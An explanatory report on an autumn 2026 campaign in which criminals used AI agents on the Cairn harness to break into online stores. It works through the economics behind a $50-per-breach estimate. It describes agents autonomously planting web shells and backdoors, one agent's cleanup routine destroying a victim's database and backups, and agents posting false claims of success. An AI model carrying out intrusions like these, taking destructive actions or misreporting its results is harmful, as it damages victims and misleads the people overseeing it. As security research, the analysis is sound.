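# The cost of AI-agent intrusions in the October 2026 campaign against more than 100 companies

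## The campaign and how it came to light

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking criminal used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, most of them online stores in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Snorre Fagerland, a threat researcher at the security company NorForge, had been watching through control panels that the criminal left open on the internet. He estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. The $50 figure spread quickly, appearing within a week in the headline of Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026) on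 a Swedish business site.

Criminals have long broken into online stores, but the estimate suggests that a sustained attempt on one particular company no longer needs a person to keep working at it. Whether $50 is the right figure for such an attempt depends on which costs one counts, and therefore on how the campaign ran.

### Agents, tokens and open weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot break into anything by itself. It becomes an AI agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools. The model proposes a step, such as opening a page or running a program. Other software carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next step. The loop can run unattended for hours. The software around the model is called a harness, and one example is Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic makes for programmers.

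Companies that run models for paying customers bill by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. They charge for the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent has to reread much of what has already happened before each new step, so a long attempt tends to cost more than a short one. Unlike a person paid by the hour, an agent adds nothing to the bill while it waits for a slow server to answer, because it uses no tokens.

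Some developers keep their models on their own computers and can cut off customers they catch misbehaving. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. Many competing hosts can then sell access to the same model, and no single company can withdraw it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is known for releasing its models this way.

*Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026) lists two agent names from the panels that point to DeepSeek. One joins Claude Code to a model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other refers to DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Fagerland treats the names only as clues because he had no invoices to check them against. If the first name is accurate, a DeepSeek model was probably running inside Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with no Anthropic model involved in that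 part of the work. Reuters's description of a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code could therefore be misread as meaning that two AIs worked side by side.

### From another company's case to the open panels

The lead came from a different investigation. Sela (2026), director of threat intelligence at the Israeli firm Gambit Security, published *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* on 22 September 2026. It described a campaign whose operator, the person who sets the agents' targets and goals, ran three open-source harnesses, one of them called Cairn.

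Three days later, on 25 September, the Chinese-speaking criminal began sending agents against stores in the four countries. The date comes from the Reuters story, which the insurance trade outlet Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

Fagerland, meanwhile, had seen a practical lead in Gambit's findings, because tools of this kind usually come with a browser-based control panel that people often forget to lock. He gives his account in NorForge's report, Snorre Fagerland (2026), *Inside Cairn*, which he signed with his first name only. He searched Shodan and Censys, two search engines that catalogue machines connected to the internet. Most of the panels he found required a login, but Cairn's were among the most neglected. The developer slabb (2026), who read Cairn's source code and ran a copy, explains in *The control panel behind a 100-site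 AI hacking spree has no login* that Cairn ships without authentication, so anyone who puts it online without adding protection makes everything on it public.

Fagerland began finding open panels about 2 October, a handful at first and then more as new ones came online while he was scanning. Some were empty, some were demonstrations, and some belonged to legitimate security teams who were testing clients' systems with permission but exposing those clients' weaknesses to anyone who found the panels. Excluding these, he judged more than 20 panels likely malicious (Reuters reported "about two dozen").

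An open panel showed the targets, the operator's instructions, the weaknesses the agents had found, whether they had got in, and passwords and keys taken from the victims. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge found hundreds of these passwords and keys, and that an automated check classed 11% of them as valid. The panels also seemed to let visitors interfere with the agents' work, though the researchers did not try this, according to Antipov's *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (2026). Fagerland blacked out the victims' details and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down.

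He then sorted the panels into clusters by language, instructions and choice of targets. By far the busiest cluster, which he labels AIA0001 (for "AI Activity"), covers 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects. A project is one task in Cairn, here one attempt against one target. The cluster's operator wrote in Chinese and aimed mostly at organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Fagerland has high confidence that the cluster is malicious. He thinks its purpose was to gain a foothold (access that an intruder can return to) in stores and their payment systems, and to make money from it later.

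The $50 estimate is based on this campaign. It is less clear how many people ran it. Reuters writes of a single hacker, while Fagerland calls AIA0001 a group in some places and an actor in others. Similarities between the panels can show that the same person, group or scripts set them up, but not how many people were involved.

The other operators had different goals. Fadda counts three clusters, each with its own strategy, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, also describes at least three actors, some seeking persistent access and some seeking money directly. Of the operators Fagerland watched, one stole a large amount of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

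All of them looked financially motivated to Fagerland. He saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, and remarked that one assumes a state's hackers know how to secure a dashboard. A later report from Amazon casts some doubt on that assumption. On 20 November the company said its analysts had found another open Cairn server on 10 September, weeks before Fagerland's searches. Its operator had used it against universities in East Asia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026), Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the operator had links to China. Such links don't make it a state operation, but evidently financially motivated criminals aren't the only ones who leave Cairn servers open. On 12 November, Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, covered another report that Chinese-speaking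 attackers had used Cairn to gain access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets.

Fagerland could study only the operators who left their panels unlocked, so his numbers exclude those who locked them. The excluded operators may be better or worse at the rest of the job, and may pay more or less for it.

### Publication, and two different counts

NorForge and Reuters both published on 19 October. Fagerland's report named no victims. Reuters, which had received the report in advance, independently reviewed the hacker's Cairn records, used them to identify the companies the agents had attacked, and then contacted those companies. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and Cummins said it was investigating. The other victims listed in the data did not reply.

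The two publications give different sizes for the campaign. NorForge counts more than 1,100 projects on the 14 panels, while Reuters counts more than 1,200 sites that the agents had tried to enter by late in the week before publication. The most likely explanation is that the agents were still at work during the counting, so a later count would be higher. Some projects may also have covered more than one site, since the typical task that Fagerland translates from the Chinese refers to shopping websites in the plural. The gap is about a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the cost estimate. However, some accounts of the campaign treat the cost per project and the cost per site as the same, and they may differ.

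### One project, from origin to goal

The project's documentation, *Cairn*, describes the software as a general problem-solving engine for any problem with a known starting point, a clear test of success and an unknown path in between. Its first example is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The developers entered Cairn in a penetration-testing contest run by Tencent Cloud with 610 teams, and it was the only entry to solve all 54 problems, although it finished third overall. They say they had never tested the system before the day of the contest and had given it no tools specific to hacking. If that is right, most of the skill comes from the model the operator chooses, and an operator can make Cairn better at breaking into systems by switching to a better model, without changing Cairn itself.

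Every Cairn project starts with an origin and a goal. In the October campaign, the origin was a store's website. According to Antipov, the goal was mainly to gain the ability to run commands on the store's server without logging in. Between the origin and the goal, Cairn builds a graph of facts, which are things the agents have found out, and intents, which are directions they have decided to try but have not yet tried. Both go on the project's shared board.

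A worker (one running agent) first tries to get from the origin to the goal directly. If that fails, the project alternates between two tasks. In the first, a worker reads the whole graph and judges whether the project has reached its goal. If it has not, the worker can post new intents. In the second, a worker claims one intent, carries it out, and posts one fact about the result. Dead ends are worth posting too, because this keeps the next worker from repeating them.

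Several workers can run on one project at the same time. They have no fixed roles, so no agent specializes in reconnaissance or in breaking in, and they share findings only through the board. A worker uses tokens each time it reads the graph, and the graph keeps growing, which is one reason to expect long, difficult projects to make up a large part of the bill.

A person can also post a note, which Cairn's developers call a hint, on the board. The agents read it the next time they check the board. Hints are optional, and the agents in this campaign did not need constant human attention.

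Fagerland described to Reuters one intrusion that illustrates the cycle. The agents first examined a big company's public application and found no weakness, which is a fact in Cairn's terms. They then searched digital records for other systems connected with the company and found a control panel open to the public. There they found a subtle flaw in how the panel processed data. After hours of trial and error, the agents reported that they had used the flaw to make the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters it was "not script kiddie stuff", a term for the work of people who run others' attack programs without understanding them.

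Successful projects in the main cluster took just under 23 hours on average, and some tasks ran for more than five days. Fagerland reproduces a graph of one project against a major US online retailer. It ends with a notice giving the agents' own assessment that they had met the goal by planting a hidden program on the site that would let an intruder return.

The operator wrote very little. The instructions sketched the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, perhaps two or three sentences of English. Reuters concluded that the hacker did almost none of the work, which seems fair for the break-ins but less so for the choice of targets. The typical task that Fagerland translates describes the stores as real ones with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, and adds that a browser-automation program has confirmed that they accept orders. So somebody had selected shops with enough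 customers to be worthwhile targets and checked that they could take orders before any agent started on them. Fagerland thinks the operator automated much of this as well, but a person still had to design the filter, and an estimate of what the agents' tokens cost doesn't include the cost of running it.

Cairn's author, who uses the name le1xia0 online, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a post on X quoted by Claims Journal, le1xia0 called Cairn an innovative multi-agent architecture that "was not designed for hacking attacks" and said that harmful use was not the intention. That statement is somewhat at odds with Cairn's documentation, which gives taking control of a target system as its example of a goal. Penetration testers routinely pursue such goals with the owner's permission, and the documentation restricts Cairn to systems whose owners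 have given explicit permission, but the software cannot verify that they have.

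## How the $50 estimate was calculated

Fagerland made the $50 estimate. Some accounts credit Sela, whose report led Fagerland to Cairn, but Sela's report came out three days before the October campaign began, so it could not have included the campaign's cost.

Fagerland had no invoices, and, according to Radar Digital, NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used. He therefore used two rougher figures: an average cost of about $5 per project, including projects that failed or stopped partway, and a success rate of about one in ten.

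### From $5 to $50

The cost per attempt is the average spending on one project, whether or not it succeeds. The success rate is the share of attempts that end in a breach. Dividing one by the other gives the cost per breach:

cost per breach = cost per attempt ÷ success rate = $5 ÷ 0.10 = $50

The average cost per project is divided by the success rate because the operator pays for failures too. A hundred projects at $5 cost $500, so if ten of them get in, each success costs $50. The formula needs only the average cost across all projects, and individual projects can differ from it. A successful project may have used more than $5 worth of tokens, since successes in the main cluster took nearly 23 hours on average, while an attempt that hit a dead end early may have used much less.

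The $50 estimate is an average cost per breach across a campaign against more than 1,200 stores, and it is a poor guide to the cost of breaking into any one of them. Suppose every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success. An operator who spent $50 on ten attempts would still have a 35% chance of breaching nothing, and would need 22 attempts, or $110, to be 90% sure of at least one breach. Over more than 1,200 targets, this kind of luck mostly averages out. Making all 22 attempts on the same store would probably go worse, because whatever kept the agents out the first time is likely to keep them out again.

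### What rounding does to the figure

According to the Reuters report that Claims Journal reprinted, the campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens on more than 1,200 sites and got into the sites of more than 100 companies. These totals don't quite match the figures above. At $5 each, 1,200 attempts would cost $6,000, and 100 successes in 1,200 attempts is a success rate of 8.3%, which gives $60 per breach rather than $50.

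If the $5,000 total is right, each attempt cost about $4.17 and each of the 100 breaches cost $50. NorForge's own count of 1,100 projects falls in between, at $5,500 in total and $55 per breach. All of these counts are minimums, however. With 120 breached companies instead of 100, the success rate would be exactly 10%, and a $5,000 total would give about $42 per breach. Rounding alone therefore leaves a range of roughly $42 to $60, and $50 is a fair middle figure.

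The 10% success rate is also uncertain. The agents were apparently still working when Fagerland and Reuters counted, and a success took most of a day. Projects started only hours earlier had already cost money but had not had time to succeed, so counting them as failures makes the rate too low. The rate could also be too high because, as Radar Digital notes, the operators used different criteria for calling a project complete. Since that remark refers to more than one operator, it is unclear whether the 10% describes only the main cluster or several operators together.

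The table gives the cost per breach for other values of the two inputs.

| Cost per attempt | 5% succeed | 8% succeed | 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $20 | $12.50 | $10 |
| $5 | $100 | $62.50 | $50 |
| $20 | $400 | $250 | $200 |
| $50 | $1,000 | $625 | $500 |

The $50 estimate would double if the success rate were half as high or if each attempt cost twice as much. Most of the uncertainty comes from the $5 cost per attempt, because there is no count of the tokens used. The counts of sites and companies put the success rate at about 8% to 10%, provided that the agents' successes were real.

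If a cheap model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each breach costs $50 on average. A model that costs more than $50 per attempt cannot beat that, even if it never fails. An operator with a short list of valuable targets might still prefer the expensive model, but one with 1,200 online stores to work through has little reason to.

### Why an agent's bill is mostly rereading

Whether $5 is plausible depends on how many tokens an attempt uses and what each kind costs. Companies that sell access to models usually charge three different prices:

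bill = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

New input is text that the model has not processed before, such as a page the agent has just fetched from the store's website. Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning and the commands it proposes, and it has the highest price per token. Cached input is text that the model processed in an earlier request. The host charges much less for it because it can reuse the intermediate results it saved. Anthropic also charges extra for adding text to the cache, called a cache write.

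The cached part is large because a model keeps nothing in memory from one request to the next. At every step the harness has to send the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and everything that has happened so far. If the first request contains *s* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then over *n* steps the model reads

*n* × *s* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

tokens in all. Take a conversation that starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each of 200 steps (round numbers, chosen only for illustration). By the last request it is 418,000 tokens long, but the model has read 43.8 million, and 99% of that is text it had read before. Doubling the number of steps to 400 raises the total to 167.6 million, nearly four times as much. A few attempts that drag on can thus make up a large part of a campaign's bill, and an estimate based on typical attempts would miss them.

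Cairn probably limits this growth by dividing the work among workers. If four workers each start a fresh conversation and take an equal share of the same 200 steps, the total is 13.8 million tokens, less than a third of the total for one long conversation. Workers also use tokens to read the shared board, and they use more as it fills up.

The proportions were similar in a legitimate project, a long one run with Claude agents in one lead session and 58 worker sessions. The build notes that cybertronai published for it cover about 1.1 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.5% of the tokens and 41% of the cost, while output made up 0.9% of the tokens and about 20% of the cost. Most of the remaining cost came from writing text to the cache, where it was stored for an hour at a time.

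The same notes correct an earlier version, which mistook the 678,000 tokens shown on the lead session's display for the project's total use. That number was only the length of the lead session's conversation at that moment, and it left out the workers. The true total was more than 1,600 times as high. Anyone who estimates token use from the outside can make a similar mistake, because the text on a Cairn board is a small fraction of what the agents read while producing it. The main thing to check is whether Fagerland's $5 allows enough for rereading.

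### What $5 buys

The agent names on the panels suggest that the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported its release on 10 September, about two weeks before the campaign started. DeepSeek built the model to make rereading cached input cheap. It says that cache charges often account for a large share of agents' costs, and that the new model's cache needs a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk storage that the previous generation's did.

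Franzen calculates that rereading the same 500,000 tokens in each of 100 requests costs an agent's operator about 15 cents on V4.1 Flash and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic released a successor on 22 September at less than half the cache price. That lowers the $25 to $10, which is still more than 60 times DeepSeek's price.

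The gap is narrower for new text and output. The next table shows how many tokens the operator can buy by spending all $5 on one kind, with the list price per million tokens in brackets. The prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, are from its release on 28 September, as listed in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5*.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 33 million ($0.15) | 1.7 billion ($0.003) | 8.3 million ($0.60) |
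| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 17 million ($0.30) | 830 million ($0.006) | 4.2 million ($1.20) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.5 million ($2) | 25 million ($0.20) | 500,000 ($10) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.25 million ($4) | 25 million ($0.20) | 250,000 ($20) |

Any real attempt uses more than one kind of token, so the calculation has to assume a mix. If a quarter of the text added at each step were the model's own output, the illustrative 200-step conversation would cost about 25 cents on DeepSeek at off-peak prices and nearly $13 on Opus 5.5. At those rates, $5 pays for about 20 such conversations on DeepSeek and less than half of one on Opus.

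The cybertronai project's token mix is more realistic, though it comes from ordinary agent work on other models, and break-ins may differ. About 94.5% of its tokens were cached input, 4.6% new input and 0.9% output. With those shares, a million tokens cost about 1.5 cents on DeepSeek off-peak, 39 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and 60 cents on Opus 5.5. DeepSeek doubles its prices for seven hours each weekday, during office hours in China, so running an agent around the clock costs about 1.8 cents per million tokens on average. At that rate, $5 buys about 270 million tokens, compared with about 13 million on Sonnet and 8 million on Opus.

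These amounts can be checked against how long the agents ran. Over 23 hours, 270 million tokens is about 200,000 a minute, or two requests a minute of 100,000 tokens each. That seems plausible for agents that spend part of their time waiting for a website to respond. Eight million tokens on Opus would allow one such request every 17 minutes, which seems too slow for agents that probed a site all day. So $5 is consistent with a campaign that ran almost entirely on DeepSeek, but not with one that relied on Anthropic's larger models at list prices. One weakness of this check is that the 23 hours is an average for successful projects only. If the failures ended much sooner, successful projects used more tokens than the average project and cost well over $5.

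### What a mixture of models would cost

If the mixture of models that Reuters described included a Claude model, even a small share of it would raise the cost noticeably. If an attempt uses 270 million tokens, sending them all to DeepSeek costs $5. Sending 1% of them to Opus 5.5 instead raises the cost to about $6.60, and sending 10% raises it to about $21, more than three quarters of which is for Opus. At a 10% success rate, a breach would cost about $210 with the 10% Opus mixture and more than $1,600 with Opus alone.

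More likely, Claude Code was only the harness. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists an option to send requests in the same format as Anthropic's models, so a tool made for Claude can run on a DeepSeek model. In that case, DeepSeek's prices apply to every token.

Even with one model throughout, the price depends on the host, and the operator may have used more than one through OpenRouter. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* compares nine hosts. One charges $0.03 per million cached tokens, five times DeepSeek's own peak price. Another charges $0.0042, and also charges less than DeepSeek for new input and output. With the mix used above, an attempt that costs $5 at DeepSeek would cost about $14 at the first host and about $4 at the second. The cost per breach would then range from roughly $40 to $145 with the same model, number of tokens and success rate.

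The harness also affects the number of tokens. For *Does your harness*, the Belgian research institute imec ran the same benchmark with several combinations of model and harness. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code produced 3.97 million output tokens and OpenAI's Codex about 2.1 million, for about the same accuracy. With Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was much smaller (3.72 million against 3.33 million). An outsider who knows the model but not the harness could therefore be wrong about the number of output tokens by nearly a factor of two.

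Each developer has its own method of splitting text into tokens and sometimes changes it. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* explains that the same text counts as about 30% more tokens on the small model Haiku 5.5 than on its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek and Claude would therefore need different numbers of tokens for the same job, and a stronger model might also finish in fewer steps. The comparison above assumes that both would need the same number. Correcting for this could change the cost ratio considerably, but it would not close a gap of more than thirtyfold.

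These checks support a rough estimate of $5 per attempt run on DeepSeek, though anything between $2 and $20 would be unsurprising. At a 10% success rate, that range works out to $20 to $200 per breach.

### Why the operator may have paid less

The estimate uses list prices. Reuters wrote that the campaign had consumed roughly $5,000 *worth* of tokens, which is more careful wording than many headlines used, because the operator may have paid a very different amount for them.

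One reason is that some companies sell a monthly subscription with a usage limit alongside access billed by the token, and a heavy subscriber can get much more than the fee would buy at list prices. Pixelhop's *Our first real test of Fable 5* describes a single session with one of Anthropic's most capable models that would have cost about $476 by the token. Pixelhop ran it on a $200-a-month plan and thought that three or four such sessions in a week would come close to the limit. At that pace the plan would cover more than $6,000 worth of tokens a month, about 30 times its price. Anthropic was due to end this arrangement on 22 June by moving the model to per-token pricing. Since the model was Anthropic's, the arrangement would have helped the October operator only if part of the work ran on Claude.

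Free credit has a similar effect on a smaller scale. DeepSeek deducts charges from a customer's free credit before using money the customer has paid in.

A criminal can also use a stolen login or key for an AI service, in which case the account's owner is billed for the tokens. The October panels held hundreds of passwords and keys from victims. It is not known whether any of them gave access to an AI account, or whether the operator would have used one that did. If the operator did, $5,000 is still a fair measure of the computing work the campaign took, but not of the money a criminal needs to start one.

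Open weights also let an operator avoid list prices by renting computers and running the model on them. For a campaign of this size, that would probably have cost more than paying by the token. A machine with four of Nvidia's H200 chips costs $18.16 an hour in imec's comparison, or about $9,200 for three weeks, and a model as large as V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, may need more than four. Renting makes sense for an operator who wants no AI company to see the requests, or who has enough work to keep the machine busy day and night.

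### How fast the bill is falling

The estimate uses October 2026 prices. Just before the September release, DeepSeek listed the older V4 Flash at off-peak rates of $0.007 per million cached tokens, $0.22 per million new input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens. With the same mix of tokens, an attempt that cost $5 in October would have cost about $7.50 on that model, or $75 per breach. The operator only had to choose the newer model to get the lower price.

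Anthropic's prices fell over the same weeks. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 for both input and output. Franzen reports Anthropic's claim that typical jobs cost about 40% less, partly because the model needs fewer tokens. On 7 October, during the campaign, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, reported that Anthropic had halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5. This lowers the cost of a million tokens in the mix above from 39 cents to 30. In November Anthropic listed its top model, Fable 5.2, at $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

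The largest price cut was among the cheapest models. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 cost. Because the new model counts the same text as about 30% more tokens, the actual saving is about 87%. Haiku 5.5 is also priced slightly below DeepSeek's off-peak rate for new input and output, so by October open-weight models were no longer the only cheap option. The two are still not interchangeable for a criminal, because Anthropic can cut off its customers.

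Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, so this price cut took about a year. If the price of a DeepSeek-class model fell tenfold over the next year, repeating the October campaign would cost about $500, or 50 cents per attempt and $5 per breach. One more cut the size of DeepSeek's in September would instead bring the cost per breach to about $33. Both estimates assume that the operator repeats the same attempts and keeps the savings.

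An operator could instead spend the savings on longer attempts or a stronger model. Each attempt would still cost about $5, but more would succeed, so the same $5,000 would buy more breaches. Once the tokens for an attempt cost 50 cents, further cuts would hardly matter, because finding the stores, running the servers and making money from the access would cost far more than the AI.

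## What counted as a successful breach

Any figure for the cost per breach depends on how many successes are counted. Zorz explains that a project in Cairn runs until the model concludes that it has met the goal, the model has nothing left to try, or the operator stops the project. A success on a Cairn panel therefore means that the agents concluded they had met whatever goal the operator set.

To meet the main operator's goal, the agents mostly had to gain control of a store's server. In a report, Snorre Fagerland interprets this as groundwork for later profit. The $50 therefore paid for access to the server, and the operator still had to find payment data, copy it and turn it into money.

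Other operators wanted more than access. One tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, and such a project could get deep into the exchange's systems and still fail. The same agents will have a lower success rate if the operator counts only stolen money as success than if access is enough. Radar Digital notes that the groups NorForge watched had different criteria for a completed operation, so comparing or pooling their success rates would be misleading.

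The count can also leave out results that are useful to a criminal, such as a working password found by a project that never reached its goal. Some of the victims' passwords and keys on the panels may have come from such projects.

### Which successes NorForge checked

Antipov reports that NorForge's researchers confirmed some results independently of the agents' reports. On the website of a large parts supplier, they found a working web shell, a small program planted on a server to let an outsider control it. This one allowed file uploads. Radar Digital also mentions direct checks that found such access tools on attacked sites.

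Neither account says how many sites NorForge checked or how it chose them. The researchers may have picked the successes that were easiest to confirm from outside. Anyone who knows a web shell's address can see whether it responds, but an outsider can't see a secret administrator account. The checks show that the agents broke into real sites, but not what share of the 100 or more reported breaches were genuine. Apart from the few breaches that victims have acknowledged, the rest of the count depends on what the agents wrote.

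Agents can wrongly report success. In Cairn, a worker that misreads a server's response may post the mistake to the shared board as a fact. Other workers then build on it, and the worker that judges whether the project has met its goal reads the same board. However, the main operator's goal of running commands on a server was easier to test than most, because an agent can run a harmless command and check the result. False successes were therefore probably a minority, although nobody has published a measurement.

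If only 80% of the reported successes were real, the cost per real breach would rise from $50 to $62.50. If only half were, it would rise to $100. Errors of this size affect the estimate about as much as the uncertainty in the token bill does.

The evidence is better for the campaign that led Fagerland to Cairn. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (another title for the September report), distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Gambit had recovered the operator's staging server, so Sela could examine stolen data directly. Gambit also checked victims' websites for malicious scripts and had the logs and the agents' own claims. Fagerland worked from control panels, so he had mostly logs and claims, plus some live checks.

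### What the companies said

The victims' statements are a separate but limited check. Deere told Reuters that it had taken remedial action and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". In the fuller version of the Reuters story in Claims Journal, SharkNinja said it had contained the threat and that the intruder had hit a standalone site with only product support information. Cummins said it was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website run by one of its vendors. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them.

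The count is four acknowledged incidents and one under investigation, out of more than 100 companies. Dividing the $5,000 by the four acknowledged incidents gives $1,250 each, but that count is far too strict, because most of the other companies did not reply, and their silence isn't evidence that the agents failed.

The statements give more detail about what the agents reached, and none describes access to a payment system. It is odd that the agents reached SharkNinja's support site, because the operator had asked for shops that accept orders. The agents may have started at a store and moved to a weaker site owned by the same company, or the operator's filter may have let some other sites through. In Cummins's case, an intruder on a vendor's website might have had no route into Cummins's own systems. In a count of breached companies, a breach of such a site counts the same as a breach of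 a company's main store.

Companies also have reasons to describe an incident narrowly, especially in the first days. A statement that there is no sign of access to sensitive data is only as reliable as the company's records of server activity. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the intruders had taken. There may have been many undisclosed thefts, or very few.

### Foothold, internal network and theft

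The word "breach" covers at least three levels of access. At the lowest, an intruder has some access to a public website, which may mean control of a single server, perhaps one run by a hosting company, with no connection to the victim's offices. At the next level, the intruder has reached the company's internal network, which holds the systems employees use and often lets an intruder move from one machine to another. At the highest, the intruder has completed a theft by copying data or moving money out.

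Most of what is known about the October campaign concerns footholds. AI agents went further in the separate Cairn campaign against at least 19 organizations, which Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, brought to light. Jones (2026) reports in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* that the attackers created administrator accounts inside a live production system. Zorz reports that this happened at a semiconductor company, where the attackers also obtained an access key that would keep working after they left.

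In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe another Unit 42 investigation, in which an attacker using AI agents breached a company's network within hours. CyberScoop reports that Unit 42 was investigating an attack that exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses across one enterprise in less than 10 hours. The two accounts may concern the same victim. An intrusion on that scale is very different from a web shell on a shop's server, so the price of one is a poor guide to the price of the other.

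It can also be hard to tell whether attackers stole data or only accessed it. At a US teachers' union, logs from the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 studied recorded access to more than a million member records. Jones says the attackers exposed that many records. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the findings did not establish that the attackers copied every record they accessed. A count of only the stolen records would therefore be lower, by an unknown amount.

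An intruder does not always have to pass through all three levels. Customers type their card numbers into a store's public website, so an intruder who controls the site can add a skimmer, a script that copies the numbers as customers enter them. This does not require access to the store's internal network. A criminal may therefore need fewer further steps to profit from a foothold in an online store than from one in a factory or a law firm.

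Attackers can also gain deep access without obtaining card data. In late November, an operator used AI agents against 26 payment and affiliate providers, according to the security company SOCRadar. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to the operating system at one payment processor, but SOCRadar found no card data from it.

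The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the victim's loss. In Sela's campaign, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed a victim's data. Antipov puts the damage at 180 database tables, including backups. The attackers that Unit 42 studied overwrote a live document for a ballot on standards at an industry standards organization. A cost per stolen card would leave out both losses because neither requires theft.

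### How the definition changes the cost

The cost of a more demanding result follows from the share of footholds that lead to it:

cost per result = cost per foothold ÷ share of footholds that produce the result

Suppose, for illustration, that one foothold in five led to usable payment data. Each such result would cost $50 ÷ 0.20 = $250, because the operator would have paid for five footholds to get it. The next table extends this illustration, but only the $50 in its first row comes from Fagerland; the shares below that row are assumptions.

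| What counts as a success | Share of reported footholds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| The agents report that they met the goal | 100% | $50 |
| The foothold is genuine | 80% | $62.50 |
| It leads to usable payment data | 20% | $250 |
| It leads to usable payment data, less often | 5% | $1,000 |

These figures assume that getting from a foothold to payment data takes no further work. If the operator spent another $5 on agents to search behind each of the five footholds, the total would rise by $25 to $275. The share of footholds that yield data matters much more than the cost of the extra tokens, at least as long as searching costs about as much as breaking in.

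Based on the campaign Sela describes, a reasonable guess is that one in five compromised companies ends up with stolen card data or a skimmer on its website. Between 10 and 15 September, the campaign's operator launched 105 projects and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". Gambit could account for stolen card data from two companies and skimmers on the websites of five. Sela does not say whether these overlap, so the total is between five and seven companies. If they were all among the 27, the share is 19% to 26%. At $50 per foothold, that is roughly $190 to $270 for each company with stolen card data or a skimmer.

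That comparison probably overstates the attacker's success. The campaign had been running since July and had affected at least tens of other companies, so some of the thefts may have happened before the six days in which Gambit counted the 27. A skimmer may also collect very little before the store removes it. If only the two companies whose card data Gambit traced count as successes, the share falls to about 7% and the cost rises to $675.

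SOCRadar's case suggests that a higher share of breaches led to stolen card data. Of the 26 providers, three lost card data, five more had confirmed exposure, and one had the operating-system access described above. If all nine count as breaches, one in three led to stolen card data, so at Fagerland's $50 per foothold, each theft of card data would cost $150 rather than $250. But these providers handled payments as their business, so attackers would probably find card data there more often than at an ordinary shop.

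Stolen card numbers vary in usefulness. Just over half of the 737,793 numbers in SOCRadar's case belonged to unexpired cards, and a quarter came with the security code that many online shops ask for. SOCRadar had not seen the numbers on sale, so it is unknown what, if anything, the thieves earned from them. An operator who counted only completed sales as successes would have to divide the cost again by the share of thefts that led to a sale, which no outsider can currently estimate.

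The success rate also depends on whether one counts operations, projects or organizations. In the campaign that Unit 42 investigated, the attackers ran 25 operations and obtained access or data at 10 organizations. EconoTimes notes that the researchers could not match each operation to a target, so these totals do not show how many operations succeeded. They therefore do not support a success rate of 40%, or of 53% if there were exactly 19 targets. The attackers also appear to have retried some resistant targets with a stronger model. Fagerland's success rate of about one in ten is a share of projects, so comparing it with a share of organizations would make his operator look less capable than the evidence warrants.

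### How skilled the agents were

Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' work, such as an intrusion in which they turned from a big company's main application to its exposed control panel. "It's not straightforward to come up with solutions like that," he told Reuters. He took the campaign as evidence that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without a person's help.

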